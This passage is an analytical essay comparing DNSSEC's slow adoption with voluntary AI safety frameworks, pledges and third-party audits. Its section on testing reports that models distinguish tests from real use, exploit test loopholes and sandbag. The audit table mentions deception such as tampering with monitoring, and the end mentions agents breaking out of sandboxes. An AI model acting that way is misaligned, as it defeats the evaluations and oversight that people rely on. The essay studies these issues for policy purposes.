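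Using DANE to approve certificates that browsers would otherwise reject was easier, because only sites that opted in would depend on it. Chrome supported something similar for a while, with the DNSSEC records inside the certificate. Google removed it because hardly anyone used it and it conflicted with two other security projects. One was retiring short encryption keys, which the root zone still used. The other was the public certificate logs, which accepted certificates only from recognised authorities to stop anyone flooding them with junk.

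Engineers then tried having the web server deliver the DANE records as part of the TLS connection, so the browser wouldn't need to look them up. APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019), by one of the people involved, describes the attempt. The method became a published specification in 2021, but without the IETF's agreement, and Rescorla wrote later that year that no browser supported it.

By then DANE had lost its other attraction, because Let's Encrypt had been issuing free certificates since late 2015. An existing authority vouched for these certificates, so they worked in the browsers people already had. A site that adopted DANE would still have needed an ordinary certificate until nearly all its visitors had browsers that supported DANE, so for years DANE would only have added to the owner's work.

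Huston thinks DANE might have eclipsed the certificate authorities if someone had proposed it in the mid-1990s. But it couldn't have worked for the general public until the root was signed in 2010, and by then browsers had been relying on certificates for about 15 years. Settling the argument over the root key two or three years sooner would have given DANE more time before Let's Encrypt, but it wouldn't have fixed the failed lookups that worried Chrome's developers.

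### Email, and uses that never developed

DANE has found more use in email. A server sending mail to someone at example.com first looks up in DNS which server accepts that domain's mail. If an attacker forges the answer, the sender may connect to the attacker's server, which can hold a valid certificate for its own name. Encryption between mail servers is also optional by default, so an attacker on the path can make the sender send the message unencrypted. No user is present to respond to a warning.

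DNSSEC protects the first answer, and DANE tells the sender to require encryption and which key to expect. Dukhovni (2025), in *DNSSEC, the DANE PKI (and OpenSSL)*, counts about 4.25 million domains whose mail servers use DANE, roughly 18% of all signed domains. Rescorla gave about 3 million in 2021. A mail company can cover many customers by publishing records for its own servers, and the servers behind those 4.25 million domains have names in only about 16,000 zones.

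Even for email, DNSSEC has a competitor called MTA-STS, a standard that lets a domain tell senders to insist on encryption and a valid certificate. Gmail chose it over DANE. MTA-STS has to be set up separately for each domain, but the owner doesn't have to sign the domain with DNSSEC.

Other engineers have avoided DNSSEC in the same way. When the IETF designed a method of hiding which site a user is visiting, it needed a safe way to publish encryption keys in DNS. DNSSEC was the obvious tool, but the IETF went to some effort in its draft to show that there were alternatives. Huston told a reader of his 2024 essay that he would not make a new type of DNS record depend on DNSSEC if he wanted it to be generally useful, because so few domains are signed.

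The claim that websites don't need DNSSEC is partly a result of DNSSEC's stalled adoption. Engineers built substitutes because they couldn't count on DNSSEC, and each substitute gave website owners less reason to sign their domains. The argument is convincing for a website deciding today, but less so as an account of what DNSSEC could have been worth if most domains had adopted it early.

### Attacks that DNSSEC would have stopped

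The dispute is over how many attacks DNSSEC would have stopped that TLS did not. The public evidence consists mainly of individual cases, and people disagree about those.

One reply to Ptacek's argument, in ZyTrax's *Why DNSSEC* (2007), was that an impostor who receives the visitor can simply not use TLS. Sites can now tell browsers to require TLS, which answers much of that objection, but a browser's warning still protects only the people who heed it. In April 2018 thieves diverted visitors from MyEtherWallet, a site for managing cryptocurrency. According to Gandi's *How to fight DNS hijacking* (2019), browsers warned of an invalid certificate, but some users logged in anyway and lost their money.

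CircleID's *Why you must learn to love DNSSEC* (2018), by the DNS provider easyDNS, argues that DNSSEC and DANE together would have largely prevented the theft. The resolvers that picked up the false address included Google's and Cloudflare's, which check signatures. If the domain had been signed, their users should have got an error with no option to continue. Paul Wouters, a DNSSEC supporter, agreed that DNSSEC would have helped, but only because of the nature of the attack (Wouters (2018), in *BGP Hijack of Amazon DNS*).

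After a wave of hijackings the following winter, Doug Montgomery of the US standards agency NIST wrote that DNSSEC could have prevented or exposed many of them, perhaps most, though he didn't know how many of the domains had been signed (Montgomery (2019), in *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking Attacks*). SIDN's *Could DNSSEC have protected the DNS against recent attacks?* is more cautious, saying that in some hijackings DNSSEC only slows intruders down by increasing the amount of data they have to change.

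A short list of known cases doesn't prove that such attacks are rare. Shulman (2014) points out that many go unnoticed unless they break something. Syrian hackers' hijacking of google.rw, for example, was discovered because people could no longer reach the site.

Certificate authorities could now supply part of the missing count. Since March 2026 they have had to check the signatures of every signed domain for which someone requests a certificate, so they can record each failure. Most failures will probably come from domain owners' mistakes. If the authorities investigated a sample of the failures and found almost no forgeries, that would give Ptacek's argument only some support, because an attacker who could choose targets would pick an unsigned domain.

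## How far AI developers have taken up voluntary safety standards

Outsiders can't test an AI safety standard the way they can test a DNSSEC signature, so adoption is easier to judge in four steps: a company signs a promise, publishes a policy that spells out the promise, does what the policy requires, and lets an outsider check. Outsiders can count the first two fairly well. Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework, and 12 have done so. The evidence for the third step is indirect, and the fourth has barely started.

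### Signing a promise

AI companies have joined at least five sets of voluntary promises since 2023.

| Date | Promise | Companies | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | 16 | Eight commitments, including protecting model weights |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16, later 20 | Publish a framework for managing severe risks |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 6 | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |
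| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 10 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Accounts differ | Ten principles for "human-centred" AI |

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check, because the companies promised to publish a document and anyone can look for it. The 2023 commitments are harder to check, because outsiders can't always see whether a company is keeping them. For example, a company can promise to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, but outsiders can't see how well it does so. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

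The September 2026 promise came out of a White House lunch. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. (The White House's later statements list SpaceX, also Musk's company, in place of xAI.) Each company agreed to four "layers" of control, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

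1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

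Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and government officials helped shape the text. So companies that would have to follow the accord wrote much of it. It fitted on one page and set no penalties or dates. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

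Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

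It is unclear who has signed the Dumfries House Principles, which were published on 4 December and grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, names companies whose staff contributed but does not name any signatories. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

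The difference matters little in practice, because the principles would be hard to break. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for people to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They also call for "prudence at the frontier". The Ditchley Foundation describes them as values for judging choices and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

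Adding up signatures would exaggerate adoption, because the same companies keep signing. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all five efforts. A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Microsoft did not join the September accord but later signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did the reverse. Microsoft and Amazon had both published safety frameworks by then, while some of the companies that signed in Seoul had not.

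### Publishing a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have kept the Seoul promise. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorted the 20 signatories as follows.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
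| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had not published one (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The total doesn't seem to have grown since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, also counts 12 developers that have one, including all six companies behind the September accord.

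The companies' 60% rate (12 out of 20) is hard to compare with the 7% of domains that are signed, because the 20 companies had all volunteered, while the 7% is a share of every domain in the world. Registries of top-level domains are a closer comparison because they are also a small group of specialised organisations, and more than 90% of them have signed their zones. The list also leaves out developers that made no promise in Seoul, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of China's best-known AI developers.

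Counting the companies that have published safety frameworks understates how many of the most capable models those frameworks cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of these models, and all three have published frameworks. If severe risks come mainly from the strongest models, a framework at one of these companies matters far more than one at Samsung. The DNSSEC signing rate has the same problem, because it counts a parked domain the same as a bank's.

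Stelling and colleagues graded the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in a 2025 study, revised in 2026. The best scored 34%.

That is a low score, but it depends on the criteria. Even the best framework lacked most of what Stelling and colleagues were looking for. The score doesn't show whether a company whose framework got 34% runs its tests carefully. The researchers graded the standing policies and left out the reports that developers publish about individual models, which would show more about what the companies did.

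A grade also applies to only one version of a company's framework. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that without a list of changes, an outsider can't tell whether the company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

### What happens to a framework after publication

An AI company can change the commitments in its safety framework while keeping the framework in place, whereas a signed domain either passes DNSSEC's checks or fails them. Zhu set out to measure how often companies make such changes and whether readers would notice.

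He collected 43 versions of the 12 developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions to compare. For 12 of their revisions, he listed every commitment in the older version and looked for its counterpart in the newer one. He classified each of the resulting 710 commitments as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new.

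A change counted as "material" if it affected what the commitment covered, who had to act, what would trigger it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow. Changing "must" to "may" would qualify, as would dropping an item from a list of risks to test for.

Of just over 300 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share is still 75% when commitments that only moved are excluded. For example, an older version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research progress compared with 2020–2024. When the company announced the newer version, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold dropped the number and the dates and compared progress with "historical rates".

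The 75% figure for weakenings excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 48% of all material changes. It is therefore safer to say that companies added many new commitments while loosening old ones than that three-quarters of their changes weakened the frameworks. About 43% of the commitments in the older versions were weaker in, or missing from, the next version that Zhu traced.

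That is a high rate of loss for anyone relying on a particular promise. The implications for safety are less clear, because some of the lost commitments may have been pointless, and counting commitments gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to stop training.

Zhu's other main finding is that for 64% of material changes, someone who read only the company's own explanation would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

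That figure includes many partial announcements. For about a third of all changes, the company mentioned the general topic, for example by saying that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, but left readers to find the details. Only 30% of changes went unmentioned. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. The people who write the announcements may be more interested in what they have added.

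A few companies dominate these results, as the table of his counts shows.

| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation published |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
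| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Anthropic accounts for 45% of the weakenings, and Meta for a third of the additions. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the weakening share from 75% to 67%, which is still a majority. But the sample covers only seven companies, most with a single revision, so the figures can't be used to predict what another company will do.

The table may also be unfair to Anthropic, the only company that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, and Zhu left those five out of the main results because readers can see every change in them. Including them would have lowered Anthropic's rate of unclear announcements. But Anthropic did not mark up the largest revision, which made 86 material changes, 58 of them not clearly announced. One unmentioned change dropped a commitment to keep a list of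 further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

xAI is at the other extreme. It published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not give it a rate and left its 88 changes out of the 64%. Counting them all as unannounced would raise the overall figure to 71%.

The biggest weakness of the study is how Zhu classified the changes. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, classified them first, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain or disputed rows. He checked the results by having the model repeat the work and by giving a sample of 50 to two other Claude models. No other person classified any of the changes, and Zhu had written the rules himself and had a hypothesis to test.

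The models agreed well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced it clearly, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On the sample, the two other models put the share of unclear announcements at 52% and 55%, against 58% in Zhu's final classification. They put the share of weakening changes at 77% and 78%, against his 85%. These differences are too small to overturn either finding. But models from one family may share mistakes, so a second human reader would be a better test than a fourth model.

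In nine cases, companies also changed a framework's text while keeping the same web address or version label. Two of these changes were material. A reader who had saved the earlier copy would have had no reason to look for a new one. The EU and California now attach legal duties to these documents, so it matters legally which version is in force.

### Doing what the policy requires

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on the eight commitments made in 2023, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

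Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero because they had disclosed nothing relevant, which pulled the average down. The other five must have averaged about 54%, close to the overall mean.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well and says nothing gets zero, while one that publishes a good description of its security and ignores it could do well. Silence is also easiest to excuse on security, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. I wouldn't conclude from the 17% that most of these companies had left their weights unprotected, but it does show that two years after making a public promise, most had given the public no way to tell whether they had kept it.

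Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. They also found that some commitments were too loosely worded. For example, if a company promises to "invest in" security, almost any spending would count, and even someone with full access to its accounts couldn't tell whether it had done enough.

Evidence of how developers actually behave tends to come out by accident. On the day of the White House lunch, The New York Times published a report based on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary, the company had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before an incident in which Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was hacked. Executives had called for faster testing, and the testing had been done without adequate security checks.

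A leak like this can show that one company fell short on one occasion. It can't show how often companies carry out the tests and delays their frameworks require, because people don't leak evidence that tests went ahead as planned. Only someone with access to the companies' records could work out that rate. DNSSEC researchers can work out the equivalent rate by counting the domains that claim to be signed but fail validation.

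### Letting an outsider check

The September accord is the first of these promises to commit the leading US developers to outside audits with deadlines, although these were set later. On 3 December, the government's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House published a list of deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement.

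| Deadline | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have independent board members review how well it is complying |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before an auditor had examined any model.

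The dates are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. That could work well if the auditors help to write demanding standards, though they would then be judging their own work. Either way, the standards are "internal", and the auditor's task under the accord is to assess whether the controls operate "as intended" by the company. Two companies could therefore both pass while holding their models to very different rules.

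Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Financial audits work in roughly the same way, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the client didn't write, and shareholders can read the opinion. Under the accord's third and fourth layers, the findings go to the board, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe would perhaps learn only that an audit took place.

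A government body could do the checking instead. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its independence is now in question. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the accord and has an interest in its success, so a favourable verdict from CAISSI would be less credible than one from a more independent body.

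Trump himself seemed to doubt that outsiders could do the job. He told reporters after the lunch that it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex. That fairly describes the technical problem, but much of what an auditor would check under the accord is simpler, such as records of whether a company tested a model before releasing it and whether anyone acted on the result.

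The frameworks themselves don't fill the gap. Zhu found only 20 material changes to commitments about involving third parties, fewer than in any of his other categories. OpenAI's first framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and its explanation of the revision didn't connect the two. That document has a detailed list of changes covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't compare the list with the texts.

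After 31 January, observers will be able to count how many of the six companies have named an auditor and announced their controls. That count would be a generous measure of the fourth step. A stricter count would include only companies whose auditor publishes what it was allowed to examine and what it found wrong.

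## The case that AI safety standards will stall for the same reasons

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between DNSSEC and AI safety standards, so any parallel has to be inferred from what happened to each. Some causes of the DNSSEC stall carry over better than others. The split between those who pay for protection and those who benefit from it probably recurs, at least for the rarest and worst risks. Difficulty is also a problem for AI safety standards, but it takes a different form and is harder to overcome, because AI experts disagree about what they are trying to show.

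### Disagreement over what shows a model to be safe

AI testing looks at least as hard as running DNSSEC. A developer needs people who understand biological weapons, computer intrusion and the inner workings of models, and it has to repeat much of the work whenever the model changes. Domain owners struggled even to copy a four-field record, so AI companies could well struggle with testing.

Registrars knew what a correct DNSSEC setup was, and two engineers who check the same domain should get the same answer. AI developers and their critics have no comparable way to check whether a model is safe. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

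A test that finds a dangerous capability is more informative than one that doesn't. If a model writes working attack code, testers know that it can, but if it fails, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability, they asked in the wrong way, or it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. There is no agreed test that would settle whether that was prudent or whether they should have waited.

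*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on AI companies, acknowledges that no set of audit criteria is both accepted and sufficiently detailed. It suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

Showing that a model is safe is harder than what DNSSEC required of registrars. Engineers made DNSSEC easier by writing software to carry out a known procedure, but they can't do the same for AI safety while experts disagree about what the procedure should establish. Registrars that couldn't manage DNSSEC left their domains unsigned, which kept the signing rate low. An AI company that can't show its model is safe can still publish a framework, run the tests it prefers and declare that it has complied, so AI standards could reach nearly full adoption on paper while doing little to settle whether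 models are safe.

Some useful questions do have plain answers, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run before a release. Developers also leave known methods unused. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, in a report on research priorities from a meeting in Singapore. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images of children fairly mature, but the field still lacks common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that people can't easily strip out of a model. This is the closest match to DNSSEC, because much of the technology exists but too few companies use it.

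### What decades of computer security standards achieved

Computer security has a longer record of testing products against a written standard. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* introduces case studies from eight fields. Stewart Baker wrote the one on cybersecurity, which starts in the 1960s, when several people began using the same computer at once and defence agencies worried about their classified files. Many experts were sure the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

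The main American attempt was the Orange Book, which the US Defense Department published in 1983. It sorted computer systems into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1. Lipner (2015), who had reviewed the text before publication, describes what went wrong in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Computer makers had discussed the ideas with the Orange Book's writers for years, so they thought they knew what evaluators would want.

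The makers were soon arguing with the evaluators over what the terms in the criteria meant. An early draft had named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out, and evaluators had to decide what counted as a "named object". An online forum about the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. For the lower classes, evaluators also demanded much more design documentation than the makers had expected, and the makers produced it to satisfy the evaluators rather than to guide their own engineers.

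A purchasing rule did raise uptake. In 1987 a government policy required agencies handling national security information to use systems in class C2, one of the lower classes. Evaluators went from completing two to four evaluations a year to completing 17 in 1994. Few customers wanted systems in the more secure classes. By the late 1990s, people who hunted for flaws in commercial software had shown that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014 the American successor to the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

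DNSSEC detects forged records where people use it, but too few people do. Most major computer makers went through Orange Book evaluations, but their customers got little protection from them. An AI standard could fail in either way, and counting adopters would reveal only a failure like DNSSEC's.

Microsoft published Baker's history and had recently employed Lipner, who wrote the other. A company that sells software and AI models has some reason to favour light testing rules. Lipner does credit the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security. He also notes that the features class C2 required are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway. Choi, a law professor writing for Lawfare, is also sceptical of federal software standards, and argues that earlier ones failed partly because developers' working practices varied too much for a single standard of care.

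### Who may inspect a model and judge the result

The dispute over the root key was about whom to trust with something everyone depended on. Inspecting AI companies raises a similar problem. A thorough inspector needs to see model weights, security arrangements and internal records that a competitor or a spy would want, so a company has good reason to refuse inspectors it doesn't trust. But if the company picks the inspector, the public has good reason to doubt that inspector.

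| Who inspects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor the company chooses | Can start at once under a private contract | Depends on the company for fees and future work |
| Government evaluators | Don't need the company's money, and can use classified information | May lack staff, and can't insist on access under a voluntary scheme |
| An auditor supervised by an independent body | More credible to sceptics | Nobody has set up the supervising body |

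The September accord relies on auditors that the companies choose. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. They want to bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and to restrict people from moving between the two. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them financially dependent on those companies.

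Brundage and colleagues report that American and British government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that testers from both governments would examine its frontier models too (*Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*). In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which Liu (2026) describes as the first federal review framework for such models. The order directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and models above a threshold become subject to government review before release.

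The review is voluntary, and Just Security, a law and policy site, objects that it can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order creates a "trusted partner" title with no established criteria, and proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. The public also can't judge the quality of a classified test.

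Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the work, overseen by a non-profit that could withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could share the power to appoint its members. The non-profit would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Industry-run oversight also has precedents. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed seven security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and chemicals, and found both federal agencies and industry consortia in charge. Several contributors to the auditing proposal work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they may gain if demand for audits grows.

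The proposal also sets out four levels of assurance, because "audited" could mean almost anything.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
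| 2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs and incident records; staff interviews | Faults in anything they didn't sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

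Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Level 1 is a modest start, since auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. Even at level 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

The 2010 root key settlement, under which ICANN needs at least three outside volunteers to use the key, is a partial model for AI safety audits. Different parties could each choose an auditor, and a favourable verdict could require a set number of auditors to agree. People would then only have to believe that enough of the auditors were honest, rather than trust every one. Level 4 comes close to this, with several independently selected teams.

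The volunteers at a key ceremony watch people follow a script, whereas AI auditors would have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, a question on which honest experts might disagree. The volunteers also have real power, while an AI company can release a model without any auditor present. A company could give auditors that power by promising not to release a model unless, say, three of five approved, but the September accord doesn't do this.

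Judging by DNSSEC, a dispute over inspectors would delay adoption but not stop it. The delay might be shorter than the roughly three-year delay at the DNS root, because each AI company can hire an auditor without waiting for the others.

The greater risk may be that a stopgap becomes permanent. The "interim" division of work at the root is still in place. Experts consulted by Microsoft found that early design choices are hard to undo, and Baker said those choices reflected the "DNA" of their moment. If the accord's six companies choose their own auditors this month, that arrangement may be hard to change later.

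### Who pays, and for which risks

An AI developer bears the cost of its safety tests and of every week they delay a model's release. If the tests prevent a disaster, most of the people they protect will not be the company's customers. A registrar that signs domains is in much the same position.

Audit fees alone probably won't deter the leading companies, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training frontier models. Delay is likely to cost them more than the fees, though Brundage and colleagues don't estimate how much. A level 2 audit takes months, and they warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

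Developers can also expect more benefit from meeting a standard than registrars got. An audit might catch a fault before it becomes an expensive incident, reassure business customers, provide evidence in court or help a company get insurance. But these rewards depend on what customers and insurers care about. A firm buying a coding assistant worries that it might delete files, and has much less reason to pay extra so that the same model won't help a stranger make a pathogen. Some insurers have begun excluding harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday operating risks than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

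The incentive problem is probably weak for ordinary faults and strong for rare catastrophes. Website owners made a similar distinction when they adopted TLS but not DNSSEC.

Auditors may also have good reason to turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check, because a lawsuit over an audit could cost them far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn that a badly drafted law could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

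### Whether internal testing is enough

Most website owners could do without DNSSEC because TLS already protected their visitors. An AI developer could likewise say that its own testing and monitoring are enough and that an outside standard would only add paperwork.

This parallel is weaker. A browser checks a site's certificate for itself, but a customer can't repeat a developer's internal tests. Government testers also found problems before release, which suggests that internal testing had either missed them or not led anyone to fix them. It is still unclear how much an outside standard would add. Even if known methods could have prevented many incidents, signing a voluntary standard wouldn't necessarily have led companies to use them.

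### A safety framework as an island of security

A safety framework that outsiders can't check resembles a correctly signed domain with no DS record. The company may run every test it promised, but the public can't confirm this through anyone it already trusts. A credible auditor's published finding could provide that confirmation.

This is an inference, and the comparison fails in several places. Signatures on an isolated domain do nothing for ordinary users, but if a company holds back a dangerous model because its safety framework requires it, everyone is safer whether or not they can verify the reason.

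The unchecked framework is also worse because people may assume that someone has checked it. A resolver can detect a missing DS record, but the public has no similar way to know that a framework is unverified.

An audit is also a weaker link than a DS record. A resolver can check a domain's records again after they change, but an audit describes the systems the auditor saw at the time. The company might later loosen a filter, give the model a new tool or run a riskier version internally.

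Even with a complete chain of trust, a valid signature doesn't show that a server is trustworthy. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its release policy without showing that the policy was strict enough.

### What would show that a cause does not recur

Pairs of audit teams could test the difficulty by independently examining the same model with the same access. If the teams in each pair usually agreed, disagreement over evidence would be a smaller obstacle than it now appears. Agreement wouldn't be enough by itself, because both teams could use the same bad standard. Models that passed would also have to cause fewer serious incidents than comparable models that failed or had no audit.

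The trust problem would look solvable if a developer gave full access to an inspector it hadn't chosen, and a second government relied on the result instead of repeating the tests.

Audits covering rare catastrophes are the ones to watch to see whether costs are the obstacle. If several developers paid for outside audits of biological risk without pressure from a law or recent scandal, and delayed a model when the auditor objected, the DNSSEC explanation would fit them badly. It would fit well if they paid only for audits of reliability and data security, which their customers ask for.

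Developers' claim that internal testing is enough would fail if outside auditors kept finding serious faults that the developers had missed. A few years of audits that found nothing new would support the claim, provided the auditors had enough access to find such faults.

Observers could track whether the frameworks are being checked by counting how many of the 12 come with an auditor's public report on what the auditor saw, what the company refused to show and which commitments the company had broken. A report of a broken commitment would be especially convincing evidence of an independent check, because a company that controlled what its auditor published would probably have kept the breach private.

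## The case that AI developers differ from registrars

A registrar loses almost nothing by leaving its customers' domains unsigned and would gain little by signing them. An AI developer has more at stake either way. If it skips safety work, one of its models may cause an expensive accident, but if it does the work and a rival doesn't, it may lose its place among the leading developers. The comparison with DNSSEC could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about whether developers will adopt AI safety standards.

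### What should make uptake easier

There are thousands of registrars, but only six companies signed the September accord, and their executives met over one lunch. A small group can negotiate, and its members can monitor each other. But small numbers don't help if nobody wants to act. GoDaddy alone could have noticeably raised the worldwide signing rate, but it had little reason to.

A developer also controls its product from training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards at three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, or closed-off test environments. When its own staff start using a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it. On public release, the company adds protections against misuse. A decision to stop can therefore take effect at once, without the handoffs that a DS record needs.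 Few people need to agree to that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

Developers also face pressure from their staff, whereas a registrar's engineers are unlikely to resign over unsigned domains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He is defending his own company's strategy, and companies can become interested in a practice without adopting it. But OpenAI's behaviour gives him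 some support. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their sandboxes.

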